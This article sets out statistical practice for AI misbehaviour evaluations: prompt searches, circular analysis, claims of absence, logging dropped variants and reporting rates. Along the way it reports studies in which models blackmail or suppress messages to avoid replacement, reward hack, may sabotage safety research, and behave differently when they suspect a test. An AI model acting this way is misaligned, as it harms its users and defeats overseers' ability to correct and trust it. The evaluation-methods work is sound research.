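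The highest elicitation probability grew predictably with the number of requests. Roughly, if the best of n prompts works once in 10^k tries, each tenfold increase in n multiplies k by the same fraction. Suppose that fraction is three quarters. If the best of 100 prompts works once in 10,000 tries (k = 4), the best of 1,000 works once in 1,000 (k = 3), and the best of 10,000 works about once in 180 (k = 2.25). When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of their forecasts about misuse. Each forecast relies on the ten highest values in the smaller set, so its accuracy can depend on which requests happen to be in that set.

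The best of 10,000 prompts works more often than the best of 100, and re-measuring it will give the same high rate, so none of this growth comes from luck in the runs. Readers who don't know that the prompt was chosen from 10,000 will overestimate how often an ordinary prompt would work. A paper that reports a rate therefore needs to give the number of variants tried as well as use fresh runs.

The number of variants tried can still mislead on its own, since Lynch's "hundreds of prompts" could describe a search that nearly always failed or one that often succeeded. Reporting how many variants came close to the published rate helps a great deal. The search method matters too. Jones and colleagues drew their requests independently from one source, whereas a researcher who keeps improving the best variant so far will probably reach a high rate sooner, so 40 variants refined this way may represent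 a more intensive search than 400 unrelated ones.

A claim about frequency requires at least the number of hits and runs from a fresh measurement, the number of variants tried, and a sentence on how the authors chose which one to publish. They should also present the rate as specific to that variant. José Orallo, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, told Transformer that it isn't enough to try a prompt and announce that you have found something. He wants to know how likely the behavior is, which conditions make it more likely, and what mechanism produces it.

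### Explaining what causes the behavior

Researchers often test a suspected cause by removing it. If a model makes threats when it faces replacement and stops when nobody plans to replace it, the prospect of replacement looks like the cause. After a search, the same pattern can appear even if that prospect makes no general difference.

This is a form of *circular analysis*. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing a manuscript* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) also calls it "double dipping" and describes it as using the same data first to decide what to test and then to test it. Noise that happened to favor the effect influences the selection, and the same noise then counts as evidence in the test.

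Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran into the problem while studying what they call unsanctioned behavior. In one of their scenarios, an assistant chooses which messages a chief executive should see, and a run counts as a hit if the assistant suppresses a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. The researchers tested which of 12 factors affect such behavior. Six are "strategic", meaning that they bear on what a scheming AI would stand to gain or lose. Examples are a threat of replacement, a conflict between the AI's goals and those of the people around it, and human review of its actions. The other six include instructions to act independently, the amount of irrelevant text, and the date. The team built 11 scenarios, several of them versions of the same story, and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. They set the factors at random and independently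 of one another, then fitted a statistical model to estimate the effect of each.

The first versions of these scenarios typically produced no hits, so the team had to change them until hits appeared. Järviniemi and colleagues explain how this could have ruined the study. Suppose a scenario includes a threat to the model and produces no hits. The researchers keep modifying it, with the threat in place, until it does. They then remove the threat, and the hits decline. This wouldn't show that the model has a broad tendency toward self-preservation, because the researchers should expect a decline anyway after tuning the scenario with the threat in place.

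The reason is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology studies* gives a medical example. People usually seek treatment when their symptoms are worst, so they tend to improve afterwards even if the treatment does nothing. Similarly, a scenario that researchers have tuned to produce as many hits as possible starts at an extreme, so almost any change to it, including removing the threat, will tend to lower the hit rate.

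An invented example shows how large the illusion can be. Suppose any given text has a 5% chance of being a "trigger", which produces misbehavior in 60% of runs, and that all other texts produce it in 1%. Adding a threat changes the text but makes it no more likely to be a trigger. A researcher rewords a scenario that contains the threat until its rate reaches 60%, and then deletes the threat. The new text has the usual 5% chance of being a trigger, so its expected rate is about 4% (0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 1%). The threat now appears to raise misbehavior from 4% to 60%. If the researcher had tuned the scenario without the threat and added it at the end, the threat would have appeared to prevent misbehavior. (Two real texts that differ by one paragraph probably behave more alike than this, so the illusion would be smaller.)

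Measuring the same two texts again doesn't help here, because both rates are correct for those texts. The error is treating the difference between them as the effect of threats in general. Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend using separate data for selecting and for testing. For this kind of research, the separate data must be new scenarios that researchers write without tuning them on the outcome, rather than new runs of the old scenario.

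While tuning, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each change on randomly chosen combinations of the factors and looked for changes that raised the average rate across the combinations. In the invented example, this would mean judging every rewording both with and without the threat, so the tuning would favor neither condition. They also tested changes on randomly chosen models, to avoid tailoring the scenarios to one of them. This makes comparisons between models fairer than after a search on a single model, such as the search behind the blackmail study.

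With these precautions in place, strategic and non-strategic factors explained the behavior about equally well. When giving the model a goal or putting it in conflict with people had a clear effect, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Threats to the model had less consistent effects. Whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything also made little difference, which the researchers take as some evidence that models respond more to the prominent features of a story than to the consequences of their actions. They caution that they described the consequences more subtly than the conflicts and threats, so the models may have paid less attention to those details.

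The precautions left several problems unsolved. Järviniemi and colleagues doubt that circular analysis seriously distorts their comparison of the factors, but they say it is hard to check how well the precautions worked. They had still optimized the scenarios to produce misbehavior, so it is unclear whether the results carry over to more natural situations. Models may treat such scenarios as role-play, and some models' outputs stated that the scenario might be a test. The researchers also say they never developed an explicit account of how the models make decisions, which they would need to tell whether a behavior was strategic in any deeper sense.

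Even after the tuning, many models produced no hits in many scenarios. GPT-5 had 678 hits in 2,248 runs of the review-compiling scenario, the one where confusion may explain some of the hits, and none in the other ten scenarios. The study's evidence about the causes of GPT-5's behavior therefore comes only from that one scenario.

A causal effect can also be real and still have an innocent explanation. In one scenario, a user asks the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counts as a hit. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email unless there was a conflict over goals. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the models that didn't send it were often asking the user for clarification, which is a reasonable response to a tense situation. From the statistics alone, this would have looked like a sharp increase in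 misconduct.

The study's disclosure is good by the standards of the field. The team preregistered its research questions, published its code and transcripts, and listed its departures from the plan, such as dropping three models that proved too expensive. The main text explains how the team tuned the scenarios, but not how many versions it tried. That omission matters less for a causal claim than it would for a claim about a rate. Readers most need to know which factors were present during tuning, which models the team used, and what counted as an improvement. Authors should also say whether they tested the supposed cause in any scenario they hadn't tuned.

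### Claiming that a model does not misbehave

When a study finds no misbehavior, readers worry that the researchers didn't search hard enough, which is the concern behind STREAM. The number of runs limits what a clean result can show. If the true hit rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of no hits in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. No hits in 300 runs therefore rules out rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long.

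Kaur applies the rule to AI safety tests. If a model produces no harmful output on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the rule puts its rate of harmful output below 0.57%, or about one in 174. That may be reassuring for rude answers but not for help with weapons. A model that produces harmful output once in a thousand requests would still have a 59% chance of producing none on all 520. To bring that chance below 5%, the test would need 2,995 requests.

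These figures assume independent runs, but runs of the same variant usually give similar results. The standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per variant and ρ is the correlation between them. Kaur treats this as a rough approximation and recommends a fuller statistical model for published figures. With 20 variants, 25 runs each and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 500 runs then carry about as much information as 147 independent ones, and the upper limit on the rate rises from 0.6% to about 2%. If all the runs of a variant turn out the same way, the 500 runs carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, and the limit is about 14%. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a report gives only the total number of runs.

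The limit also applies only to the kinds of scenario the researchers tried. Kaur notes that a model could behave harmfully only in situations that rarely come up in the test but constantly in real use. The test would then put no limit on the rate users experience, however many runs it included.

Counting runs makes even less sense when a person or an auditor model adapts to the target's replies, since Kaur argues that the whole campaign is then one trial. A single campaign can still be strong evidence if it distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones well. Kaur imagines one that draws out harmful behavior from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it draws out no harmful behavior from the target, the odds shift toward safety by a factor of nine. If it also succeeded against 85% of the safe models, the same failure would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.5. To estimate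 the success rate on dangerous models, researchers need a *positive control*, a model already known to have the dangerous capability or behavior. They run the same search on it and report how often the search succeeds. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result.

The sabotage study by Souly and colleagues, also from the UK AI Security Institute, makes a careful claim of absence. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. In each scenario, the target model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has a chance to sabotage safety research without anyone noticing. The scenarios varied in the motivation for the research, the research activity, whether the research would change the target model itself, and whether the target model worked alone or with a user. The team gave the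 target models a realistic imitation of a coding tool. In the main scenarios, the auditor model's instructions gave finding misalignment as its ultimate goal. The team found no confirmed case of sabotage by any of the four models.

The researchers chose some of the research motivations because earlier versions of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 had reacted to them in unusual ways. This tailoring strengthens a claim that these models don't often misbehave, because the team looked where trouble seemed most likely, but it would weaken a claim that they do. The result is less reassuring for GPT-5, since nobody tailored the scenarios to it and the team couldn't read its full reasoning.

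The two newer Claude models also refused to help in many of the runs. An open refusal is not sabotage, but a run that ends in refusal shows little about what the model would have done if it had taken on the work. If a third of 300 runs ended in refusals, only 200 would bear on that question, and the upper limit would be 1.5% instead of 1%. Authors should therefore report refusals separately.

The auditor model complicates the counting further because it can rewind a conversation and try a different approach, often after the target refuses or says that it may be in a test. One run can therefore contain several branches, and Souly and colleagues distinguish three ways to score it: by the last branch only, by whether the behavior appears in any branch, or by the average over all branches. For a claim of absence, the any-branch count is the safe choice, because under the last-branch count a hit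 would go uncounted if the auditor rewound past it. Souly and colleagues used the any-branch count for their sabotage results.

It is unclear how well their method would have detected real sabotage. They say the grading model was hard to tune because they had no confirmed cases to tune it on, so they relied on people to review transcripts. Checking the runs that the grader flagged removes false alarms, but it can't find sabotage that the grader missed. Testing the method on a model deliberately trained to sabotage research would have provided a positive control.

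Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they covered a limited set of scenarios, and that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident that nobody would catch it. With reasoning on, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and the pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, more runs in similar scenarios will keep lowering the 3/n limit without adding evidence about how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

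A claim of absence should come with the number of scenarios and variants, the number of runs of each, the auditor's instructions, the number of refusals, and the result of any positive control (or a statement that there was none). Authors should also list any variant they dropped after it produced hits, and explain why. They may have had good reason to reject the variant as unrealistic, but its hits could also be the only evidence against their conclusion.

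## Recording the search and the variants that were dropped

Authors can report these numbers only if someone wrote them down during the search, because an AI experiment leaves few other records. A study of human participants involves recruitment, payment and ethics review, which limit how many versions researchers can try. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) points out that running another version of an AI experiment takes seconds and costs pennies. After three months of trying new versions, few researchers could say how many versions of an email they tried or why they dropped a particular one.

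Vaccaro proposes a form for researchers to complete before they collect their main data. One part covers earlier trials: how many versions of the prompt the researchers tried, which models they used, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Vaccaro doesn't regard trying fifteen prompts as misconduct, but thinks readers should know about it, since the researchers may have kept the last one because it gave the expected result. Researchers need to keep a log from the first day to fill in the form accurately.

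### Choosing the unit and the budget

The researcher first decides what counts as one variant. The simplest rule is that any change, even a corrected typo, to what the target model reads or can do makes a new variant. Running the same variant on a second model or with different settings doesn't make a new one, but the researcher counts those runs separately.

Without a rule, authors can choose the unit for counting variants after seeing the results. For the same search, an author with a striking demonstration would rather report "three scenarios", while an author claiming that a model is safe would prefer "two hundred rewordings". Even a short list can be ambiguous. Turtayev and colleagues describe nine winning entries in the Misalignment Bounty. Two of them use the same number-guessing challenge with nearly identical prompts, so a reader could count nine variants or eight scenarios. It helps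 to give each variant a number, the name of its scenario, and the number of the earlier variant that the researcher adapted. Readers can then count either way and trace the changes that led to the published version.

Next, the researcher sets a budget and a stopping rule, such as "200 variants, ten runs of each, then stop". Without one, the researcher may stop on a lucky streak or carry on until something turns up. In a clinical trial, checking the data at five points, each time with the usual 5% threshold, raises the chance of a false positive to about 19%, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting such trials. The guide also cites a review of 143 trials that stopped early because the treatment seemed to work. The trials with the fewest recorded events, such as deaths or relapses, tended to show the largest benefits, as one would expect if some had stopped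 when chance favoured the treatment.

The same thing happens within a variant if the researcher gives promising variants extra runs and abandons the others after two or three misses. A variant with two hits in its first three runs appears to have a 67% hit rate, and a researcher who stops there won't see any misses that would have followed. A fixed number of runs per variant avoids this.

The researcher can still adjust the search in response to results if the plan specifies the adjustment beforehand. In Vaccaro's example, researchers lengthen the context by 500 tokens (the units of text a model processes) if accuracy in a pilot test falls below 20%. A researcher studying blackmail might plan to include a deadline in all later variants if the first 50 produce no hits. Going over budget is also acceptable if the log gives the date and the reason. The CONSORT guide asks authors to report why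 a trial ended and who made the decision, and both facts belong in a search history too.

### Logging each variant

The table shows what to log for each variant, with invented entries from the email-assistant study.

| What to log | Example entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Variant, scenario and parent | Variant 41, replacement scenario, adapted from 37 | Readers can't tell forty rewordings from forty different ideas |
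| Exact model version and date of the runs | The full version name, 3 March | The provider may have changed the model behind a familiar name |
| Settings | Temperature (how random the output is), reasoning on or off, length limit, retries | A change in settings looks like the effect of a change in wording |
| Full prompt, documents and tools | Saved files, not a summary | Nobody can rerun the variant |
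| Runs started, runs completed and hits | 10, 9, 1 | Failed runs disappear from the count |
| Definition of a hit | Version 2, adopted 1 March | Early and late counts measure different things |
| Reason for the change | "Made the chief executive unreachable, because the model kept emailing her" | Readers can't tell a repair from added pressure |
| What became of the variant | Dropped on 4 March, no hits | Authors have to guess the reason later |

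Several of these fields come from Vaccaro, who wants researchers to record the exact prompt, the limits on time, length and retries, and a dated version name rather than just "GPT-4". Vaccaro also encourages them to keep all inputs and outputs, since a provider can alter a model's behavior without changing even the full version name.

Details like these can decide the result. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift estimates toward a number one has just seen. The test crossed nine models with three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for handling outliers, for a total of 2,430 combinations. The measured effect ranged from the reverse of anchoring to stronger anchoring than people typically show. An author could have picked a few of these combinations and reported either that models anchor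 as people do or that they don't anchor at all.

The definition of a hit often changes too, because the first transcripts include cases the researcher did not anticipate. This is harmless if the researcher keeps the old transcripts and rescores them under the new definition. The researcher should log the reason for each change before running the next variant, because someone who already knows that adding a deadline produced blackmail may honestly remember adding it "for realism".

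The largest gap in most logs is probably at the start. Before building anything, a researcher pastes a rough version of the scenario into a chat window to see whether the idea is promising. If the model does nothing interesting, the researcher forgets the idea, and the log begins with the ideas that seemed promising. These trials are also poor data, because chat apps usually add their own system prompt and may not show the exact model version. Researchers can avoid both problems by running early trials through the same script as later ones. Failing that, they can write one line per session, giving the date, the idea and a rough number of attempts. A summary such as "About 30 informal trials of six ideas, two of which we pursued" is imprecise, but readers couldn't learn it any other way. A similar gap occurs when an AI model drafts 50 variants and the researcher runs and logs only the ten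 that look most likely to work.

### Freezing the chosen variant

Once the researcher has picked a variant to publish, they should freeze it and record the time in the log. They save every file that the target model will see, along with the settings, the model version and the scoring instructions. At the same time, they log how many fresh runs there will be and the rule for discarding a run as unusable. To show later that nobody edited the files, the researcher can compute a digital fingerprint of them and send it to a colleague or a public registry. This is much less work than the tamper-evident record of the whole research process that Navaie proposes, and it protects the step where an unnoticed edit would do the most damage.

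Researchers usually spoil a freeze by making small repairs. Twenty runs into the fresh measurement, for example, a researcher might notice that an email has the wrong date, correct it and carry on. The correction itself may be harmless, but people look harder for flaws when the results disappoint them, so a series of such repairs will tend to raise the hit rate. A repaired variant should get a new number, and its fresh runs should restart from zero. If the provider has updated the model since the search, the new runs measure a different model, and the author has to say so.

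### Sorting the reasons for dropping a variant

Dropping a variant doesn't bias the result if the reason for dropping it would have applied whatever the target model did. This is normally true when the email tool was broken or the variant duplicated an earlier one. Dropping a variant because the target model didn't misbehave makes the misbehavior look more common than it is, and dropping one in which it did misbehave has the opposite effect.

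Some technical reasons for dropping a variant depend on the outcome. For example, a tool might crash only when the assistant tries to send a threatening email, so dropping the crashed runs removes the hits. When two variants are near duplicates, the researcher may keep the one with more hits.

In *Audit tools of the trade*, for example, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) compared auditor models working with different background material. In one part of the study, a safety filter blocked requests to the auditor GPT-5.6 Sol as a possible cybersecurity risk when it had no extra material or had records of the target's past behavior, but not when it had a software codebase. Counting only the runs that were not blocked would have compared conditions that had lost very different numbers of runs, so the researchers left that auditor out of the analysis for the affected behavior and explained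 why. They also excluded two runs that were too long for one of the judging models to read. This exclusion could affect the results, because the target may behave differently in long conversations than in short ones.

Runs in which the target model suspects a test are harder to classify. If the model writes that the situation looks like a test and then behaves well, the run is weak evidence of what it would do in real use, which is a good reason to exclude it. But in the 2025 blackmail study, Claude resorted to blackmail far more often when it concluded that the situation was real, so excluding suspicious runs tends to raise the hit rate. Suppose a variant has five hits in ten runs, and the model voices suspicion in four of the five misses. Excluding those four raises the hit rate from 5 out of 10 to 5 out of 6. The exclusion also misses any suspicion the model doesn't put into words.

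The other disputed reason for dropping a variant is that its scene looked unrealistic. A researcher who judges realism after reading the transcripts will easily find flaws in the scenes where nothing happened. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which describes an update to an automated testing tool, borrows a distinction from Souly and colleagues between two kinds of cue that suggest a test. Some cues come from the environment, such as a tool that gives inconsistent replies or a user who behaves implausibly. Researchers can usually fix these, and dropping a variant for one of them is much like dropping it for a broken tool. Other cues belong to the task, such as unusual authority or access to secrets, and removing them would change what the scenario tests. An author who drops variants for a task cue should check whether the published variant has it too.

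Making a scenario more realistic can also change the result. After Anthropic did this, several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. The researchers read the transcripts and concluded that some models had probably missed the opportunities to misbehave, which now came later and among routine material. A drop in misbehavior after such a change therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the earlier misbehavior was caused by an unrealistic scenario.

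For both disputed reasons for dropping a variant, the model's suspicion and the variant's lack of realism, the researcher should write the rule before the search. For example, the rule could be to drop a variant if the model voices suspicion in at least half of that variant's runs. A colleague who hasn't seen the results can judge realism from the variant's text alone. The researcher should keep the hits from dropped variants in the log, so that the paper can report the result with and without them.

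### Drawing the flow diagram

Clinical trials have a standard way to report how many participants dropped out and why. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the current version of a reporting standard that dates from 1996. It includes a 30-item checklist and a flow diagram that follows participants through enrollment, assignment to a treatment, follow-up and analysis. At each stage, the diagram shows how many people remain, how many left, and the reasons they left.

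The accompanying guide requires authors who exclude a participant after random assignment to state what the deviation was and exactly why it led to exclusion, rather than just writing "protocol deviation". An AI researcher who writes only that 30 variants "failed quality control" omits the same information. The guide also separates participants who could not be traced from those the investigators chose to remove, because that choice can bias the result. In a search, the first group corresponds to runs lost in a server failure and the second to variants the researcher rejected.

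The following example is invented. A researcher writes 200 variants of the email-assistant scenario and starts ten runs of each. The email tool fails in 30 variants, leaving no usable runs. In another 20, the target model's output expresses suspicion of a test in at least half of the runs, and the researcher drops them under a rule written beforehand. The runs of these 20 variants contain no hits. Of the remaining 150 variants, 110 produce no hits and 34 produce one each. The other six produce 6, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 3 hits, or 26 between them. The researcher freezes the variant with 6 hits in 10 runs.

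| Stage | Variants remaining | Variants dropped here, and why | Hits in the dropped variants | Does the reason depend on the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written and started | 200 | 30: email tool failed | No usable runs | No |
| Usable runs | 170 | 20: model voiced suspicion of a test | 0 | Disputed |
| Kept for comparison | 150 | 110: no hits | 0 | Yes |
| At least one hit | 40 | 34: only one hit | 34 | Yes |
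| Two or more hits | 6 | 5: fewer hits than the chosen variant | 20 | Yes |
| Chosen and frozen | 1 | None | Not applicable (6 hits in the chosen variant) | Not applicable |

A reader who saw only the last row would know that the assistant made threats in six runs out of ten. The other rows show that most usable variants produced no threats at all, and that the chosen one was barely ahead of two others. They also point to the transcripts most worth checking, because in 34 variants the whole case for misbehavior rests on a single run that a classifier may have misread. (Turning these counts into an overall rate requires a decision about which rows belong in it.)

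The fresh runs go in a separate part of the diagram, below the frozen variant. The standard advice for clinical trials is to analyze all participants in the groups they were randomly assigned to, even if they stopped taking the drug. Similarly, every fresh run should count unless it is unusable under the rule the researcher wrote when freezing the variant.

The counts in the upper part of the diagram matter far more for a search than for a trial. People who leave a trial before random assignment are mostly ineligible or unwilling, and the CONSORT guide treats their number as relevant only to how far the result generalizes. The investigators normally haven't seen these people fail to respond to the drug. In a search, researchers drop variants almost entirely before the freeze, and mostly because of the outcome.

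Trial authors have tended to leave these counts out. *A review of reporting of participant recruitment and retention in RCTs* covers 133 trial reports from six leading medical journals. Of these, 64 had a complete flow diagram, 41 a partial one and 28 none. Authors reported what happened after random assignment much better than what happened before it, and only just over half gave the number of people excluded during the early stages. Journals that want a search history from AI researchers would probably have to ask specifically for the early stages.

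### When an AI model does the searching

Automated tools now produce much of this record. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool in which an auditor model does most of the testing of a target model, and Lynch and colleagues used it for their 2026 study. The researcher writes a *seed instruction*, often a single paragraph describing the situation and the behavior to look for. The auditor then invents the user, writes the target's system prompt, makes up any tool replies, and conducts the conversation. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript. Anthropic says testing an idea this way takes only minutes of hands-on effort, which also makes it easy to run a very large search.

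Petri runs on Inspect, an evaluation platform from the UK AI Security Institute. It saves a log of each audit by default, according to its current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. Researchers can view the conversation as the target model received it, or switch to a view that includes the auditor's reasoning and tool calls. These logs supply most of the fields in a record of the search, but they don't include the reason someone rewrote a seed, and researchers can still delete disappointing results.

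Automation also makes variants harder to count. Two runs of the same seed can have different users, documents and system prompts because the auditor generates new ones each time. Under the strict rule, every run is then a variant that ran only once. It makes more sense to count seeds and runs, and to say that the details varied within each seed. If an author turns one striking conversation into a fixed scenario, the other runs of that seed belong in the history as variants the author passed over.

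A large search can produce thousands of transcripts, more than anyone will read. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes a companion tool that searches transcripts with *scanners*, functions that each look for one feature. Scanners already exist for refusals, signs that a model knows it is in a test, and attempts to use unavailable tools. These features closely match common reasons for dropping a variant, so a researcher could use the scanners to fill in much of the flow diagram.

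UK AISI recommends reading some transcripts by hand first and later checking a sample of each scanner's results against human judgments. Without this check, a faulty scanner could put variants in the wrong row of the diagram. In the invented example, 150 variants showed too little suspicion to be dropped under the rule. A scanner that wrongly flagged one in ten of them would remove 15 more, nearly doubling the number dropped for that reason. The sample should include transcripts that the scanner didn't flag, so that the researcher can find any suspicion it missed.

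### The auditor's setup as part of the history

Since the auditor writes most of each variant, anything that influences the auditor shapes the search. The record needs to include the auditor and judge models, the full seed text, and any reference material or extra tools the auditor had. It also needs to include several settings. Meridian Labs lists a default limit of 30 turns per conversation. By default, the auditor can rewind a conversation and try again, and a filter that screens its messages for realism is off. If an author writes only "we used Petri", readers can't tell whether any of this changed.

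The seeds have a search history too. Anthropic advises researchers to brainstorm widely, draft rough seeds, and discard those that seem redundant, unclear or unlikely to be informative. They then try the remaining drafts on a few models, sometimes including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily, and revise each seed after reading the transcripts. Petri 2.0 added 70 new seeds to the original 111, but the announcement doesn't say how many drafts Anthropic discarded. Someone who runs the standard set once, unchanged, is still using scenarios that other people selected. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores depend on the proportion of seeds that could plausibly bring out each behavior, which it calls "largely arbitrary". Comparing models on the same seeds is safer, though the results may still favor models unlike those used to test the drafts.

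Slater and colleagues measured how much the auditor's background material matters. They used Petri to test coding assistants for three behaviors. The clearest results concern *reward hacking*, which here means making a project's automatic checks report success without doing the work being checked. Two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, each tested two target models. The auditor received either no extra material, a real codebase to use as inspiration, or transcripts of the target model on ImpossibleBench (a published test of the same behavior) plus the abstract of the paper describing that test. The basic seed instruction stayed the same. Each combination had 20 runs, except one that lost two, and a panel of three judge models scored each run from 1 to 10. The table gives the average scores for reward hacking.

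| Auditor | Target model | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5 looks nearly free of reward hacking in one cell of this table and very prone to it in another, although the model is the same. The figures are average scores, not frequencies, so a rise from 1.7 to 6.1 doesn't mean the behavior became three or four times as common. An average of 5.5 could come from 20 runs with moderate reward hacking, or from ten runs with none and ten with the most extreme kind.

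The researchers had expected the transcripts to help by showing the auditor how the target model tends to behave, but when they reran the test with the abstract alone, they still saw most of the increase. The abstract describes tasks made impossible by a conflict between the instructions and the tests, so perhaps the auditors copied that idea to trap the target. Adding the abstract changed the scores more than switching between the two target models did. An author could easily leave such background reading out of a disclosure, thinking of it as context rather than part of the method.

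The reason the codebase lowered the scores is less clear. Slater and colleagues suggest that it may have made the auditor less inventive, or that a more realistic setting made the target less likely to cheat. With GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor, the scores were already close to the minimum, so the codebase could not lower them much.

Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the other two behaviors, going along with harmful requests and endorsing a bad code change under pressure. When the researchers used another team's description of reward hacking, the transcripts no longer raised the scores, though a collection of codebases still lowered them for three of the four pairs. All the tests involved coding, and no human judges scored the runs. The results don't show how far other researchers' figures would move with a different auditor setup, but they are a good reason to report the setup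 in full and to try more than one.

The paper is also a useful model of disclosure. Slater and colleagues print the auditor's instructions word for word, including a wrong citation that they noticed only after collecting the data. They report that they replaced their first judge model because it refused too often. In one run the auditor's tool calls came out as plain text, so no audit took place, and they say they kept the run in the data with the lowest score. In a footnote, they mention that they tried other behaviors, such as resisting shutdown, and dropped them because they rarely occurred. This is clearly selection based on the outcome, and many authors wouldn't have mentioned it. They don't say in the footnote how many behaviors they dropped or how many runs each one had.

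### Publishing the rejected attempts

Authors can also let readers examine the rejected attempts. For its 2025 Misalignment Bounty, Palisade described the nine winners and published all 295 submissions it received. Each contributor supplied a prompt, a description and a self-contained software environment. The organizers ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 in each environment, had a language model check the logs for genuine misbehavior, and then reviewed the examples themselves. Because the submissions include the environments, readers can rerun a rejected entry, try it on a newer model, or apply a different definition of misbehavior to the whole set.

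The reasons for rejection are harder to recover. Turtayev and colleagues list eight criteria. An entry could fail, for example, because the agent did no real harm, the prompt was contrived, the situation was implausible, or the story took too long to explain. In their account of the method, they don't report how many of the 286 unsuccessful entries failed on each criterion, or how many the language model had screened out before a person looked. A reader who finds a rejected entry in which the agent plainly lies can't tell whether the judges missed the lie, thought the prompt had invited it, or had seen too many like it.

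A flow diagram, by contrast, gives the reasons variants were dropped but no way to check them. Authors should publish both if they can, with a row in the dataset for each variant and a column for the reason it was dropped. If a variant is too dangerous to release, its row can stay in the dataset with the prompt removed.

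## Reporting how often the behavior appeared

A complete log lets researchers calculate several rates from the same search, and the highest can be fifteen times the lowest. In the hypothetical search of 200 email-assistant variants, the researcher froze a variant that had produced threats in six of its ten runs, then ran it 100 more times and counted 31 threats. The table lists the rates calculated from the log.

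| Rate | Count | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 of 10 pilot runs of the chosen variant | How did this variant score when the researcher picked it? |
| 31% | 31 of 100 fresh runs of the chosen variant | How often does this exact variant produce a threat? |
| 27% | 40 of 150 variants | How many variants produced at least one threat in ten runs? |
| 24% | 40 of 170 variants | The same, counting the 20 variants dropped because the model suspected a test |
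| 4% | 60 of 1,500 runs | How often did a run in the search end in a threat? |

All five are correct, but only the 31% can be reported as a measured rate for the published variant. The researcher picked that variant because of its results in ten pilot runs, so the 60% is partly due to luck.

The 31% needs a margin of error. A common choice is the *Wilson interval*, which for a hit rate p in n runs is

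(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 31 hits in 100 runs, it goes from about 23% to 41%. Simpler formulas break down at the extremes, where no hits in 20 runs would give a margin of zero. The Wilson interval for that result goes from 0% to 16%. Applied to the ten pilot runs, the formula gives 31% to 83%, but it assumes that nobody chose the variant for its score, so the researcher shouldn't publish that interval.

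The 27% and the 4% describe the search as a whole. In the 27%, a variant with one threat counts the same as a variant with six. The 4% doesn't show how unevenly the threats were distributed, since six variants produced 26 of the 60. The 4% also depends on every variant having had the same number of runs. Adding the 100 fresh runs to the total would raise the rate to 91 out of 1,600, or 5.7%, only because the most productive variant had been run more often. The researcher should therefore report fresh runs on a separate line.

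The 20 variants in which the model suspected a test contained no hits, so including them lowers the 27% to 24% and the 4% to 3.5%. The difference is small, and an author can report both sets of figures in a few words. The 30 variants with a broken email tool should stay excluded. Dividing by all 200 variants would give 20%, but it would count a software failure as good behavior.

Jones and colleagues define three measures of this kind for large sets of prompts. *Worst-query risk* is the highest hit rate of any prompt, *behavior frequency* is the share of prompts whose hit rate exceeds a chosen threshold, and *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one hit when every prompt runs once. If the pilot rates in the invented search were exactly right, running each of the 150 variants once would produce at least one threat 99.9% of the time, even though 96% of the runs in the search were harmless.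 The statement "the model made threats during testing" may therefore describe a result that almost any large search would produce.

### Why none of these is a rate for ordinary use

How often an assistant makes threats in ordinary use depends on how often users put it in each kind of situation and how often it makes threats there. The fresh runs estimate the second quantity for one situation. If one email session in a million closely resembled the frozen variant, that situation would add about 0.3 threats per million sessions. If one in ten thousand did, it would add 31. The log doesn't show how often such sessions occur, because it records only situations that the researcher invented. The 4% is no better an estimate of the ordinary rate than the 31%, because the researcher wrote all 150 variants to give the assistant a reason to make threats.

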